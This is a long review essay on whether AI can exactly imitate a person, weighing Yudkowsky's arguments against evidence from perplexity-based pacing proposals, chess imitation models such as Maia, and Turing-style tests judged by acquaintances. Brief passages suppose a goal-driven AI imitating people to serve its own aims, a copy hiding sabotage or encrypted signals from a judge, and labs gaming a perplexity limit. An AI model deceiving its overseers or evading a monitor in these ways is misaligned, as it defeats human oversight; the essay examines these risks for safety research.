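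If the true rule is in the set, Bayesian inference limits how much worse a learner can do than that rule. The learner gives every rule a starting weight, then shifts weight towards the rules that predict well. Suppose shorter rules start with more weight, and the true rule, which takes *K* bits to describe, starts with 2⁻ᴷ. Because the learner's forecast is a weighted average of all the rules' forecasts, it gives any sequence of events at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true rule gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total penalty exceeds the true rule's by at most *K* ln 2. As the number of messages grows, the excess per message shrinks towards zero, and the learner approaches exact imitation on the kinds of messages it sees.

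For a rule as complicated as a brain, *K* might be so large that a lifetime of messages wouldn't be enough to make the guarantee useful. One forum commenter, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, calls this regime "pseudorealizability", meaning that the network is big enough to represent the brain but gives it very little weight at the start. The commenter thought the networks of the time were still too small to represent a brain, though they were getting closer.

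A capable learner could make up for the low weight with knowledge from elsewhere. For example, evolution favoured brains that save energy, so a learner that understood evolution could rule out many possible brains before reading any emails. The commenter argued that reasoning this good probably requires an agent with its own aims, and that such an agent is simpler to describe than a faithful copy of a brain. Training would then find the agent first, and the agent would imitate people to serve its aims.

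This would be a problem for anyone hoping to train a trustworthy copy, but it depends on two contestable assumptions. One is the commenter's theory that a system can't reason at that level without also pursuing goals. The other is that training mainly favours rules with short descriptions. Another participant suggested that speed matters more, because a network has limited time for each word, and methods with short descriptions, such as trying many possibilities in turn, tend to need a lot of computing. The commenter also couldn't name a concrete task that would show when the change was coming.

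A simpler weakness in Yudkowsky's premise is that a learner's hypothesis space can contain brains even if the learner isn't intelligent. A very short program can list every possible computer program in order of length. If a computer can reproduce the target's behaviour at all, a program that does so is somewhere on the list. That program would be hard to find, because there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, and a brain would need vastly more bits than that. The premise therefore has to be about finding the right program in a reasonable time. That program might also be much simpler than a brain, since a copy that only writes text can leave out everything the brain does to control breathing and balance.

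### From modelling a person to superintelligence

Yudkowsky gives the least support for the last step of his argument. He says that the imitator must be able to learn systems equivalent to brains, then adds that he sees "no way that we're not talking about a superintelligence here".

He has good grounds for thinking that exact imitation would need a lot of general ability. A copy of a researcher has to be able to prove and explain whatever she could. The system that learns to imitate her must also be extremely good at inferring how people think from what they write. But a superintelligence has to excel in nearly every field, and a system with one researcher's abilities and a superhuman skill at inferring how people think might be no better at physics than she is.

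Yudkowsky would doubt that such a lopsided system is possible. He discusses a much easier target, people with an IQ of 90 thinking for a single day, and argues that an AI able to imitate them must be able to think about whole systems roughly like them. He expects it could also do powerful engineering, unless it could somehow simulate people doing engineering without being able to do any itself. He calls this system a very powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with human-like breadth). This is less than the superintelligence he thinks a perfect copy requires, but he doesn't say how much less.

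One reader of the exchange objected to the word "superintelligence" because it suggests a sudden change in kind. Learning systems differ by degree in how much time and data they need, how complex the data can be, and how well the results carry over to new cases. Some already beat people at predicting share prices without trying to escape human control, and the reader saw no reason why a superhuman neuroscientist should be different. This objection works better against Yudkowsky's fear of superintelligence than against his premise that exact imitation requires it. A superintelligence could be harmless, and then it would matter much less that it had to exist before the copy.

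The process that produces the copy may not need to be intelligent. The procedure that trains a neural network isn't intelligent, but it produces capable models. If it could produce a human-level copy directly, no superintelligence would exist at any stage.

A participant in the forum discussion thought that aiming a crude procedure directly at one person would be inefficient, because it needs a lot of data about that person and has to hit a small target. A crude procedure that produces a general AI can leave the AI to work people out from much less data. The reply was that the procedure could just as well produce a powerful general predictor and leave that to work out the person. This is fair, but it supports much of Yudkowsky's argument, because a predictor that can reconstruct a mind from scattered evidence is a formidable system even if it has no goals. The direct route doesn't need such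 a predictor, but it needs more computing and more records. Its success then depends on whether enough records exist, which has little to do with intelligence.

### Training against a judge

Developers could also train a copy without scoring its predictions. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one program learns to generate samples while another learns to tell them from real ones. The generator only has to produce something the target might have written, rather than predict what she actually wrote, so it avoids the difficulty with hashes. For this reason, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* describes predicting text as a much harder task than the one a GAN learns.

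The disadvantage is that a generator improves only where the judge detects a difference. For example, a copy might sign off with "Cheers" 30% of the time every day, when the target does so mainly on Fridays. A judge who never sees the date has a distinguishing advantage of zero on sign-offs, so training doesn't correct the mistake. A judge who sees the date has an average advantage of 0.2 on a single email, so training can continue until the copy treats Fridays differently.

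Yudkowsky thought this brought back the original problem. He argued that the judge has to be at least as smart as the generator, and that developers have to trust it because a dishonest judge could let sabotage through. He saw no way to find a trustworthy judge that was easier than finding a trustworthy superintelligence. He then added a note that, after another five minutes' thought, he might see how to do it with GANs. He didn't describe the method, and he expected it to fail for imperfect imitations. Christiano replied that problems of this kind tend to be either impossible or far easier than the rest of alignment.

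Whether the judge must be as smart as the generator depends on what the judge has to catch. Checking an output is often easier than producing it. For example, a judge can quickly tell that a text doesn't match a given hash, even though it could never work out the text from the hash. But encrypted signals are easy to hide, and even a much smarter judge may never find them. A modest judge might therefore be enough to train a copy that people can't tell from the target. Exact imitation attracted Yudkowsky because the copy would have no hidden extras, however, and no judge might be good enough to certify that.

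Scoring predictions against recorded words needs no judge, but it tests the copy only in situations that the records cover. Sabotage that is rare enough also hardly changes the score, which led to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano over the number of samples.

### Text prediction as a yardstick

If predicting people's words can take more intelligence than people have, then success at prediction might measure intelligence beyond the human level. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed roughly this use in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). He attributes most of the intelligence of modern AI to a single process, training a system to compress or predict a very large body of data. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average penalty per word or piece of a word. A model with a perplexity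 of 8 is as uncertain as if it had to choose between eight equally likely words.

Pachocki suggested that labs agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor what AI does. About a week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

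Perplexity is closely related to exact imitation, because the average penalty is the sum of two parts:

average penalty = *H* + *D*.

*H* is the unpredictability of the text itself, which even an exact imitation can't avoid. *D* is the KL divergence between the writers' probabilities and the model's, and it is zero only if they match. In the example of the Friday sign-offs, *H* is about 0.47 and *D* about 0.14. Labs can measure *H* + *D* for the text they use, but nobody knows *H*, so they can't tell how close a model is to exact. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list not knowing *H* among four difficulties that Pachocki himself raised. They would still welcome a limit on perplexity as one measure among several.

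Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called the proposal valuable but saw three drawbacks. He explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. According to a Chinese news report on the article, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same average penalty but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on prediction would have stopped the less capable model first.

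Kaplan also thinks labs could easily cheat by changing the training so that the prediction score gets worse while the model stays just as able. Larsen et al. illustrate the same weakness with a model that never uses the letter Z. A lab could surely make such a model extremely capable, but it would do badly at predicting ordinary text. Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also responded that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

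OpenAI's figures show that models can become much more capable with little improvement in prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from the move to models that reason before they answer. Prediction has improved again since GPT-5.3, with a very large gain by GPT-6.2.

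The long flat stretch supports Yudkowsky's claim about the narrower target, since one would expect it if people are easier to surpass than to imitate. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 counts somewhat against his claim that better imitation requires a more capable system, since the weaker model was the better predictor. Neither is strong evidence about exact imitation. All these models are far from exact, and perplexity averages over a huge number of writers, so a model's score can improve without the model getting better at predicting one particular person.

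## Evidence from chess: playing better versus playing like someone

Chess is a good test of Yudkowsky's claim that copying a player is harder than beating one, because researchers can measure both. Programs have been able to beat any human since 2005 at the latest. People have also played billions of games online, and some players have left records of tens of thousands each, so researchers have plenty of data for training a program to play like one of them.

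Researchers usually measure imitation by move-matching accuracy, which is how often a program, given positions from a player's real games, picks the move the player made. Most positions have at least 20 legal moves, so random guesses would be right about 5% of the time or less.

### Models of players at one level

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, first tested ordinary chess engines. They took 10,000 games for each of nine rating bands between 1100 and 1900 from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating is about 1500 and the best players exceed 3000. They left out each side's first five moves, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the player's clock.

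Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, matched 33–41% of the human moves. Chess sites usually weaken an engine by limiting how far it looks ahead, but this didn't make Stockfish play more like a human. Its strongest versions predicted players' moves best at almost every level, although they would have easily beaten all of those players. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%.

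The researchers then built Maia, which uses Leela's design but learns from human games, 12 million for each rating band. It predicts the most likely human move without looking ahead. The best version predicted 53% of moves correctly, and each version did best on players near the level it had learned from. Adding look-ahead lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Training on 12 million human games let Maia predict a club player's next move only about half the time, though the researchers point out that the same number of games is enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play.

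### Models of one player

To copy individuals, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, fine-tuned Maia separately on the games of each of 400 players. On games held back from training, the personal models beat the nearest general version of Maia by 4–5 points on average. The gain depended on how much the person had played:

| Games by the player | Nearest general Maia | Personal model |
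|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, personal training made the model worse. The researchers suspect overfitting, meaning the model learned accidents in those games as if they were habits. If a player once gave away a bishop while distracted, the model may predict the same mistake again. With many more games, such accidents average out.

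Above 5,000 games, each doubling added about one point, and further doubling soon becomes impractical. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. At the same pace, 40,000 games would take 8,000 hours.

Tang and colleagues' system, Maia4All, learns to imitate a player from just 20 games. It starts from Maia-2, a single model that covers all skill levels and represents each rating band by a list of numbers. The researchers first trained it on "prototypes", players with long records whose ratings span a wide range, and gave each prototype a separate list. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes whose moves are most similar and blends their lists. Further training then adjusts only the new player's list, leaving the rest of the model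 fixed to guard against overfitting.

With 20 games from a player, Maia4All raised the accuracy of predicting that player's moves from about 51.4% to 53.2%, a gain comparable to what the earlier method got from 5,000 games. Using 500 games added less than another half a percentage point. Maia4All learns quickly because it can represent a new player as a mixture of players in its training data. An exact imitation would also need to capture how the player differs from all of them, and Maia4All learned little about that from the extra 480 games.

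### Results from 2026

General models have improved more than personal ones. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 scores 57.1% on a test where the original Maia scores 51.6% and the language model GPT-3.5 scores 53.7%. Maia-3 is also given the last few positions of the game, which helps because players follow plans. The same network design, trained on engine games instead, added more than 100 rating points to Leela and helped it win tournaments against fields including Stockfish.

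*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) raised the figure slightly in November by giving a similar model the players' clocks. It scored 57.9%, compared with 57.5% for Maia-3 on the same positions. The clock mattered most when players were nearly out of time. There, humans blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model with the clock on 11.4%, and a version without it on only 9.5%. The version without the clock also predicted that players would think for 3.1 seconds, when they actually took 1.2. It imitated people less well because it played too well, and it needed information that the human players had rather than more skill.

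Very strong players are different, because engine analysis makes their moves easier to predict. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) has Maia-3 propose 16 likely moves, has Stockfish evaluate each one, and trains a small network to adjust the probabilities. For players rated above 3000 in blitz (fast games), this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. The evaluations helped most when Maia-3's favourite move was a tactical mistake that the human had avoided. They made little difference for players rated 2500–2800. A version for the board game Go likewise improved predictions for professionals but not for amateurs. This supports Yudkowsky's second premise, that an imitator needs the target's abilities, because predicting a player who calculates well requires some calculation.

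Giving Matilda the player's identity added only a further 0.2 points for these elite players. Carlson used just 32 numbers to describe each player, so a richer description might add more. The gain was larger for Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, than for most. On 373 of his moves, Matilda's average penalty was 6.2% lower than Maia-3's, and 9.6% lower when it had the numbers describing him. A version without the engine did worse than Maia-3 on his moves.

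### How high accuracy could go

Even a perfect copy of a player would not match every move. Tang and colleagues put the maximum match rate for amateurs far below 100%, because the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. A perfect copy would vary in the same way, so it would match fewer of the player's moves than a program that always chose the player's most likely move.

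So 58% might be close to the maximum possible or far below it. Finding out would require seeing the same person face the same position many times, which almost never happens after the opening. In McIlroy-Young and colleagues' study of 400 players, by the time each side had made 15 moves, only 0.02% of positions had also occurred in the player's training games.

The average penalty gives firmer evidence, because the players' own unpredictability adds the same amount to every model's score. For players rated above 3000, Maia-3's penalty was 1.165 nats per move, while Matilda's, with personal numbers, was 0.899. Maia-3's probabilities must therefore differ from the players' own by at least 0.27 nats per move. After about 17 moves, a judge who knew the players' true probabilities could reach odds of 100 to 1 that a human was playing rather than Maia-3. Maia-3 had few elite players to learn from,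 so this gap may be smaller for ordinary players. Nobody knows how far Matilda's probabilities are from the players' own.

A model can match a player's overall distribution of moves more closely while predicting individual moves less accurately. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 famous players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. Training on each player raised accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%, and adding a search of possible continuations cut it to 26.3%. However, the search also reduced the difference between the model's overall distribution of moves and the player's from 0.141 to 0.101, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two sets of games by the same player differed by only 0.046, so the imitation was still clearly imperfect. The researchers warn that the search may have improved the score simply by making the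 model's moves more varied.

### Recognising a player is easier

Programs are much better at recognising players than at playing like them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 personal models on 100 games by an unknown player from the group, and guessed that the player was the one whose model predicted the most moves. They were right 98% of the time, and 99% of the time when they used only the player's blunders, so people's mistakes are at least as distinctive as their good moves.

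This works even though each model is only slightly better at predicting its own player's moves. The researchers give typical accuracies of 55% for the right player and 50% for anyone else. A player makes about 4,000 moves in 100 games, so the right model predicts about 2,200 of them correctly and a wrong one about 2,000. Luck typically shifts each total by only about 30.

Openings make players even easier to recognise, because many players use the same few repeatedly. Without each side's first 15 moves, the success rate fell from 98% to 55%. Recognising a player takes only a few reliable differences from the other candidates, but a copy has to get everything right, including the habits the player shares with everyone else.

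A program can even recognise players without being able to make a move. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to turn each game into a list of numbers, with similar lists for games by the same person. From 100 games, it identified the player among thousands with 98% accuracy. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that both recognises players and imitates them. It recognised players among 47,864 candidates with 94.4% accuracy, but its models of individual players matched only 45–69% of their moves.

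*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) found a similar gap among eight elite grandmasters. Hanna trained a model of each one on games against players outside the group, then had the models play one another. Each player's own model fitted that player's moves best, but it improved on a general model of elite play by less than 0.01 nats per move. Hanna also compared the openings in the simulated games with those in 1,609 real games between the same players. The best personal method reduced the total variation distance from 0.55 to 0.44. Sampling error from the small number of real games would by itself produce a distance of about 0.32, so it doesn't fully explain the remaining 0.44. Some of the rest may come from how particular pairs of players respond to each other, which the models couldn't learn from games against outsiders.

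### What chess says about the premise

The order of events fits Yudkowsky's first premise. Programs could beat every human player about 15 years before Maia, and six years after Maia the best general model still fails to predict about four in ten human moves. But chess exaggerates how much harder it is to imitate people than to beat them, because far more work has gone into winning. Monroe and colleagues report that the Stockfish project tests more than 10,000 possible improvements a year on thousands of processor cores, while Dziwniel and Lu trained each of their models on a single graphics card.

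Chess gives much less support to the claim that imitation needs a superintelligence. Stockfish is a stronger player than Maia but was at least 10 points worse at predicting club players' moves, so imitation does not simply improve with ability. Even predicting elite players, which does require an engine, only requires one that is superhuman at chess.

The imitators' mistakes show that the task is hard, but greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily fix them. If a player chose a move because she was tired, a superintelligence with the same game records might fail to predict it, and so might an exact copy of her. Other mistakes come from having too few of her games, and a cleverer system could reduce these by learning more from each one. Maia4All did this by using what it had learned about other players, without being any better at winning.

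## Conversation tests judged by people who know the person

A chess player picks from a few dozen legal moves, but someone writing a message can say almost anything. Researchers who test imitations of people in conversation therefore mostly rely on human judges instead of checking for exact matches. The best-known example is the Turing test.

Language models can now pass the three-party Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had 284 people play 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When its instructions only said to convince the judge that it was human, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.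 GPT-4.5 was the same model under both sets of instructions, so much of its success came from having a suitable character to play.

Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was one of the better clues, because judges were often right when they decided a partner was human for not knowing something that any AI would know. A machine imitating a human therefore has to hide some of its abilities.

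### Why one person is harder to imitate

Judges in an ordinary Turing test have never met the human they are talking to. According to Jones and Bergen, judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people behave, so a machine can do better than real people by matching that idea more closely. The machine can also play whichever character works best, while a system that imitates a particular person has to play that person. If it puts a laughing emoji in every other message, a stranger has no reason to be suspicious, since plenty of people do that, but a friend may know that the target rarely uses emojis.

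Even a little shared background may help a judge. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, won 65% of its five-minute games when the players were people recruited online, but only 45% when they were students at the same university. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could ask about campus slang and places to have lunch.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how friends and strangers judged imitations of one person. A volunteer gave the researchers an archive of 72,652 messages from about ten years of private conversations. They used it to build five imitations from Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model with 7 billion parameters. Some imitations used fine-tuning, some looked up old messages or stored memories, and some did both. The volunteer and all five imitations answered 60 questions, half everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. Judges saw the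 six answers to each question in random order and ranked them by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a short profile.

The friends put the real answer first more often than any imitation, and ranked it significantly higher than the best imitation. The strangers ranked an imitation that used stored memories but no fine-tuning significantly higher than the real answers, even though the friends found systems without fine-tuning the least convincing.

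One question was whether the volunteer preferred big cities or the slower pace of smaller ones. The volunteer chose big cities outright. The system with memory but no fine-tuning gave an answer that favoured big cities but included an occasional wish for the quiet of a small town. On average the judges ranked that answer last, although it was sensible and many people would give it.

Only one person was imitated in this study, and the judges saw single replies rather than conversations. A friend who could ask follow-up questions would have had much more evidence.

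### How often imitations fool acquaintances

Two other studies used live chat. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built imitations of 12 people and recruited 114 participants who knew them, from casual acquaintances to close family. In each three-minute chat, the participant had one partner, either the real person or a system imitating them. Topics ranged from whether pineapple belongs on pizza to a favourite holiday. The participant then rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human) and learned the truth before the next chat.

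The researchers gave three large commercial models a sample of the target's messages in their instructions. They also fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on the target's past conversations. All the systems in the table could look up memories that a language model had summarised from old messages. The pass rate is how often participants took the partner for the real person.

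| Partner | Pass rate | Judges' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sample messages only | 5.4% | 0.65 |
| o1, sample messages only | 12.5% | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sample messages only | 25.0% | 0.46 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25.4% | 0.45 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35.1% | 0.35 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the full set | 44.4% | 0.26 |
| The real person | 70.5% | – |

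Participants took the real people for machines in almost 30% of chats, so the best system's pass rate of 44.4% should be compared with the real people's 70.5%, not with the 50% of a coin toss. When judges meet one partner at a time, their distinguishing advantage is the difference between how often they accept the real person and how often they accept the imitation, which here is 0.705 − 0.444, or about 0.26. With 108 chats with the system and 285 with real people, this gap is much too large to be chance.

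Training on the target's messages mattered more than general ability. Llama 3.1 at this size is much weaker than GPT-4o, o1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet at most tasks, but here it matched the best of them after training on 500 examples and did clearly better with the full set. This resembles the chess results, where Maia predicted club players' moves better than far stronger engines did. But the researchers didn't fine-tune the stronger models, so the study can't show whether a more capable model would have imitated the target better after the same training.

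Increasing the number of examples from 500 to 4,000 raised the pass rate by about 10 points, though with roughly 100 chats per system, each step in the table is uncertain. Guo and colleagues also found that their best system improved as they gave it more of the volunteer's history, up to about eight years. Beyond that, the scores levelled off and then fell slightly, perhaps because the oldest messages no longer resembled how the volunteer wrote. A program, not the friends, gave these scores by counting the words and phrases an imitation shared with the real reply. Even an exact imitation of the volunteer would get a modest score on this measure, so the levelling off may be a poor guide to how convincing the system was.

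In Shi and colleagues' study, people who often texted the target were better at spotting the imitation, as were people with more experience of AI. Siblings and good friends who rarely texted the target had trouble, perhaps because someone can know a person's voice and opinions very well without knowing how they punctuate.

### Against the real person

In Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game, the judge talks to both candidates at once. They first tried it without a machine, with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. The judges found the target in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%, which is not distinguishable from guessing.

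A friend doing an impression of the target passed in 13 of 30 ten-minute rounds. A friend's impression is not a close copy, so passing this test is weak evidence that a machine closely copies the target.

The machine was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, imitating the paper's lead author. The researchers did not fine-tune the model. For each reply, the system retrieved 50 extracts from the author's message archive and combined them with a description of his writing style, the results of a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography. The judges were 20 of his friends and colleagues, who had known him for 2 to 13 years. They knew that one player was an impersonator, but not that it might be a machine.

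In 10 rounds, the system took the author's place against a friend who was also imitating him, and the judges chose the system as the real author in 7. In another 20 rounds, the author himself played against the system, and the judges chose correctly in 13.

Neither result is strong enough to show that the system imitates the author imperfectly but better than his friends do. A judge who tossed a coin would get at least 13 out of 20 right about 13% of the time. The observed accuracy of 65% gives a distinguishing advantage of 0.30, but the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, so the judges might have been unable to tell the author from the system, or very good at it.

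If judges were right 65% of the time, a study with 20 rounds would produce a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 85 rounds. The result of 7 in 10 is weaker evidence still, since judges guessing at random would favour the system at least that strongly in 17% of studies.

The comparison was also uneven because the author held two conversations at once, while a separate copy of the system handled each of its conversations. This may have made him less attentive and less like himself than usual. The judges had also read the system's messages in an earlier round. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge both problems and offer the apparent ranking of friend, system and author only as a hypothesis.

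The result fits the larger study by Shi and colleagues. Their judges saw one partner at a time, so the pass rates aren't directly comparable, but psychologists have a standard way to convert between the two designs. It assumes that how genuine a partner seems to the judge varies along a bell curve. Real people passed 70.5% of the time and the best system 44.4%, which puts the centres of their curves about 0.68 standard deviations apart. Judges who saw both partners together would then choose the real person about 68% of the time. That is close to the 65% result, but with only 20 rounds the match could easily be luck.

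Both tests were also short. Wellyanto and colleagues barred personal questions, and most of their rounds ran for the full ten minutes. Shi and colleagues allowed personal questions, but their chats lasted only three minutes. A longer conversation that allowed personal questions would give friends many more chances to notice something wrong.

### What gave the imitations away

After the games, Wellyanto and colleagues asked their judges what they had noticed. The system had picked up the author's habits but overdid them. One friend mentioned too many emojis, and another had seen "Yo bruh" three times in messages with the same structure. A third pointed out that the system wrote "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation, when the author usually saves it for the end.

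Overuse like this is easy to detect even if each message looks normal. Suppose the target uses an emoji in 20% of his messages and the copy uses one in 50%. Each message from the copy then gives, on average, about 0.22 nats of evidence that the sender is the copy. The system sent about 14 messages per game when it stood in for the author, which would provide about 3.1 nats, or odds of 23 to 1. A friend doesn't calculate this but may well sense that somebody is trying too hard.

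The system also didn't disagree enough. One judge called a player incompetent as a test and got no reaction, when the real author "would've pushed back". Another thought the author would have been more proactive. This failing matters more than emojis do for safety plans that rely on imitation, because developers would want a copy of a trusted researcher largely for her judgement, including her willingness to say that a plan is bad. A copy could have her style but lack that judgement.

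The instructions may have contributed to the problem. The model was instructed to stay on topic and to avoid repeating itself, but it still repeated itself. Wellyanto and colleagues think the instruction to stay on topic may have discouraged arguments.

The system also handled shared memories poorly. In one game, the real author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party, and this helped the judge identify him. The system received the same exchange but didn't follow up on it. In another game, the system brought up the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, for no apparent reason. The judge had to look it up and wasn't sure that the author had ever been to New York.

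Giving a system more memories isn't enough to solve this. Shi and colleagues' memory system raised their best model's ratings on personal topics from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 7, but its ratings on general topics fell from 3.5 to 3.2. The model sometimes forced a remembered detail into a conversation where it didn't belong, which a person would usually know not to do.

Different ways of building an imitation led to different mistakes. The large models given only sample messages tended to be too enthusiastic, whatever personal details they included. The fine-tuned models sounded more natural but sometimes changed the subject without warning. Shi and colleagues suspect this came from the training data. Friends often text about something that has just happened, such as a bus going past or a goal on television, and a model trained only on the text learns to change the subject for no apparent reason.

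Guo and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning mainly helped their system match the volunteer's style in everyday chat, while looking up old messages helped it give the volunteer's actual opinions. When asked about films, the system with only fine-tuning answered briefly that it liked mysteries and science fiction. The system that only looked up messages named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. Systems that combined both methods did best when the friends judged them.

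Some failures came more from missing information than from poor imitation. Shi and colleagues' participants reliably exposed the systems by asking about the latest Super Bowl halftime show or what was happening around the target. The models had no access to recent news and no physical location. Developers could give a system the news and the target's location, but without them even a more intelligent system would still fail.

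How a person writes also depends on who is reading. An early version of Wellyanto and colleagues' system was polite and reserved when it used only the author's family messages, and flirted aggressively when it used only his dating app messages. Both styles came from genuine messages, but neither would have fooled a colleague. The final system used all the messages together, and the researchers think future systems should take account of the writer's relationship with the reader.

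### Newer models

All these imitations used models from 2024, and Google has since retired the one that Wellyanto and colleagues used. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but not in live conversation or with judges who knew the people. It used posts by users of a Chinese microblogging site, messages from the chat service Telegram, and speeches by characters in eight novels. A model read background, typically 15 to 30 earlier messages, posts or actions, then had to pick the person's real next reply from four options.

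Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 47.5%, GPT-5 scored 71.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 76.2%. On a smaller set of questions that human readers also answered, a majority of the readers chose correctly on 66% and GPT-5 on 60%. Newer models are much better at this task, and by late 2025 they were near the level of people who had read the same few messages.

Writing the reply was harder than recognising it. When GPT-5 wrote its own replies, another copy of GPT-5 compared each one with three decoys and ranked it first 48.5% of the time. In a separate comparison with what the person had actually written, its replies averaged only 2.13 on a scale from 1 to 5 for matching opinion, logic and style. Programs that model chess players show a similar gap between recognising a player and playing like that player. The 2.13 is hard to interpret because no one knows what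 the people themselves would score if they answered the same message twice.

Some people who have built replicas of themselves report more impressive results. In a 2025 forum discussion, one participant described a replica that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 and drew on eight megabytes of the participant's text. They used it to criticise research ideas and moderate a group chat. They thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model that could sometimes think like a particular person instead of just answering in roughly the right style. They also suggested that Yudkowsky's institute build a replica of him. A team of such replicas could question each new version of an AI during training and might notice dangerous behaviour early.

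Another participant was sceptical. In their view, models trained to talk like someone still have the usual faults of language models: they make things up, get distracted and don't learn from experience. These faults would make a replica as poor at research as any other model. Not learning is particularly serious in a copy that has to work for a whole day.

The reports of success are hard to assess because the builders judged replicas of themselves. They know better than anyone whether an answer reflects their own thinking, but they also want the project to work and may mainly remember the best answers. The evidence would be stronger if colleagues couldn't tell the replica's criticisms of a new idea from the builder's own.

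### Programs as judges

A program can count features of a text that a friend would not notice, such as how often the writer uses each kind of clause. Researchers have long used programs to work out who wrote a text, and the same methods can help detect an imitation.

Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, tested two programs on 600 passages from sources such as novels, news articles and podcasts. Each program received 500 words by a human author and two possible continuations, one by the author and one by a language model told to continue in the same style. One program converted each text into numbers describing its style and chose the continuation whose numbers were closest to the opening's. Its developers had trained it to produce similar numbers for texts by the same writer, even on different topics. The other program was GPT-4o, with instructions to pick the author's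 continuation.

The style program was right 82% of the time when GPT-4o had written the imitation and 81% when Llama had. GPT-4o was right 68% of the time on its own imitations and 85% on Llama's. The two programs did well on very different kinds of text. On transcripts of speech, the style program was always right, while GPT-4o recognised the real speaker only 33% of the time when the imitation was its own. On fiction imitated by GPT-4o, GPT-4o was right 96% of the time and the style program 70%. A judge that used each program on the kind of text it judged best would be more accurate than either program alone, so a single program's score can make an imitation look better than it is.

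These imitations were easy to catch because the models had seen only 500 words by each author and had no special training. The programs may also have recognised the typical style of a language model, which would reveal that a machine wrote the text but not how well it imitated the author.

### Imitating published authors

Training a model on an author's books removes many of those typical signs. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and the models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, working from a description of what happened in a real passage by the author. Readers then saw the real passage with one human and one machine imitation,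 and chose which imitation better captured the author's style.

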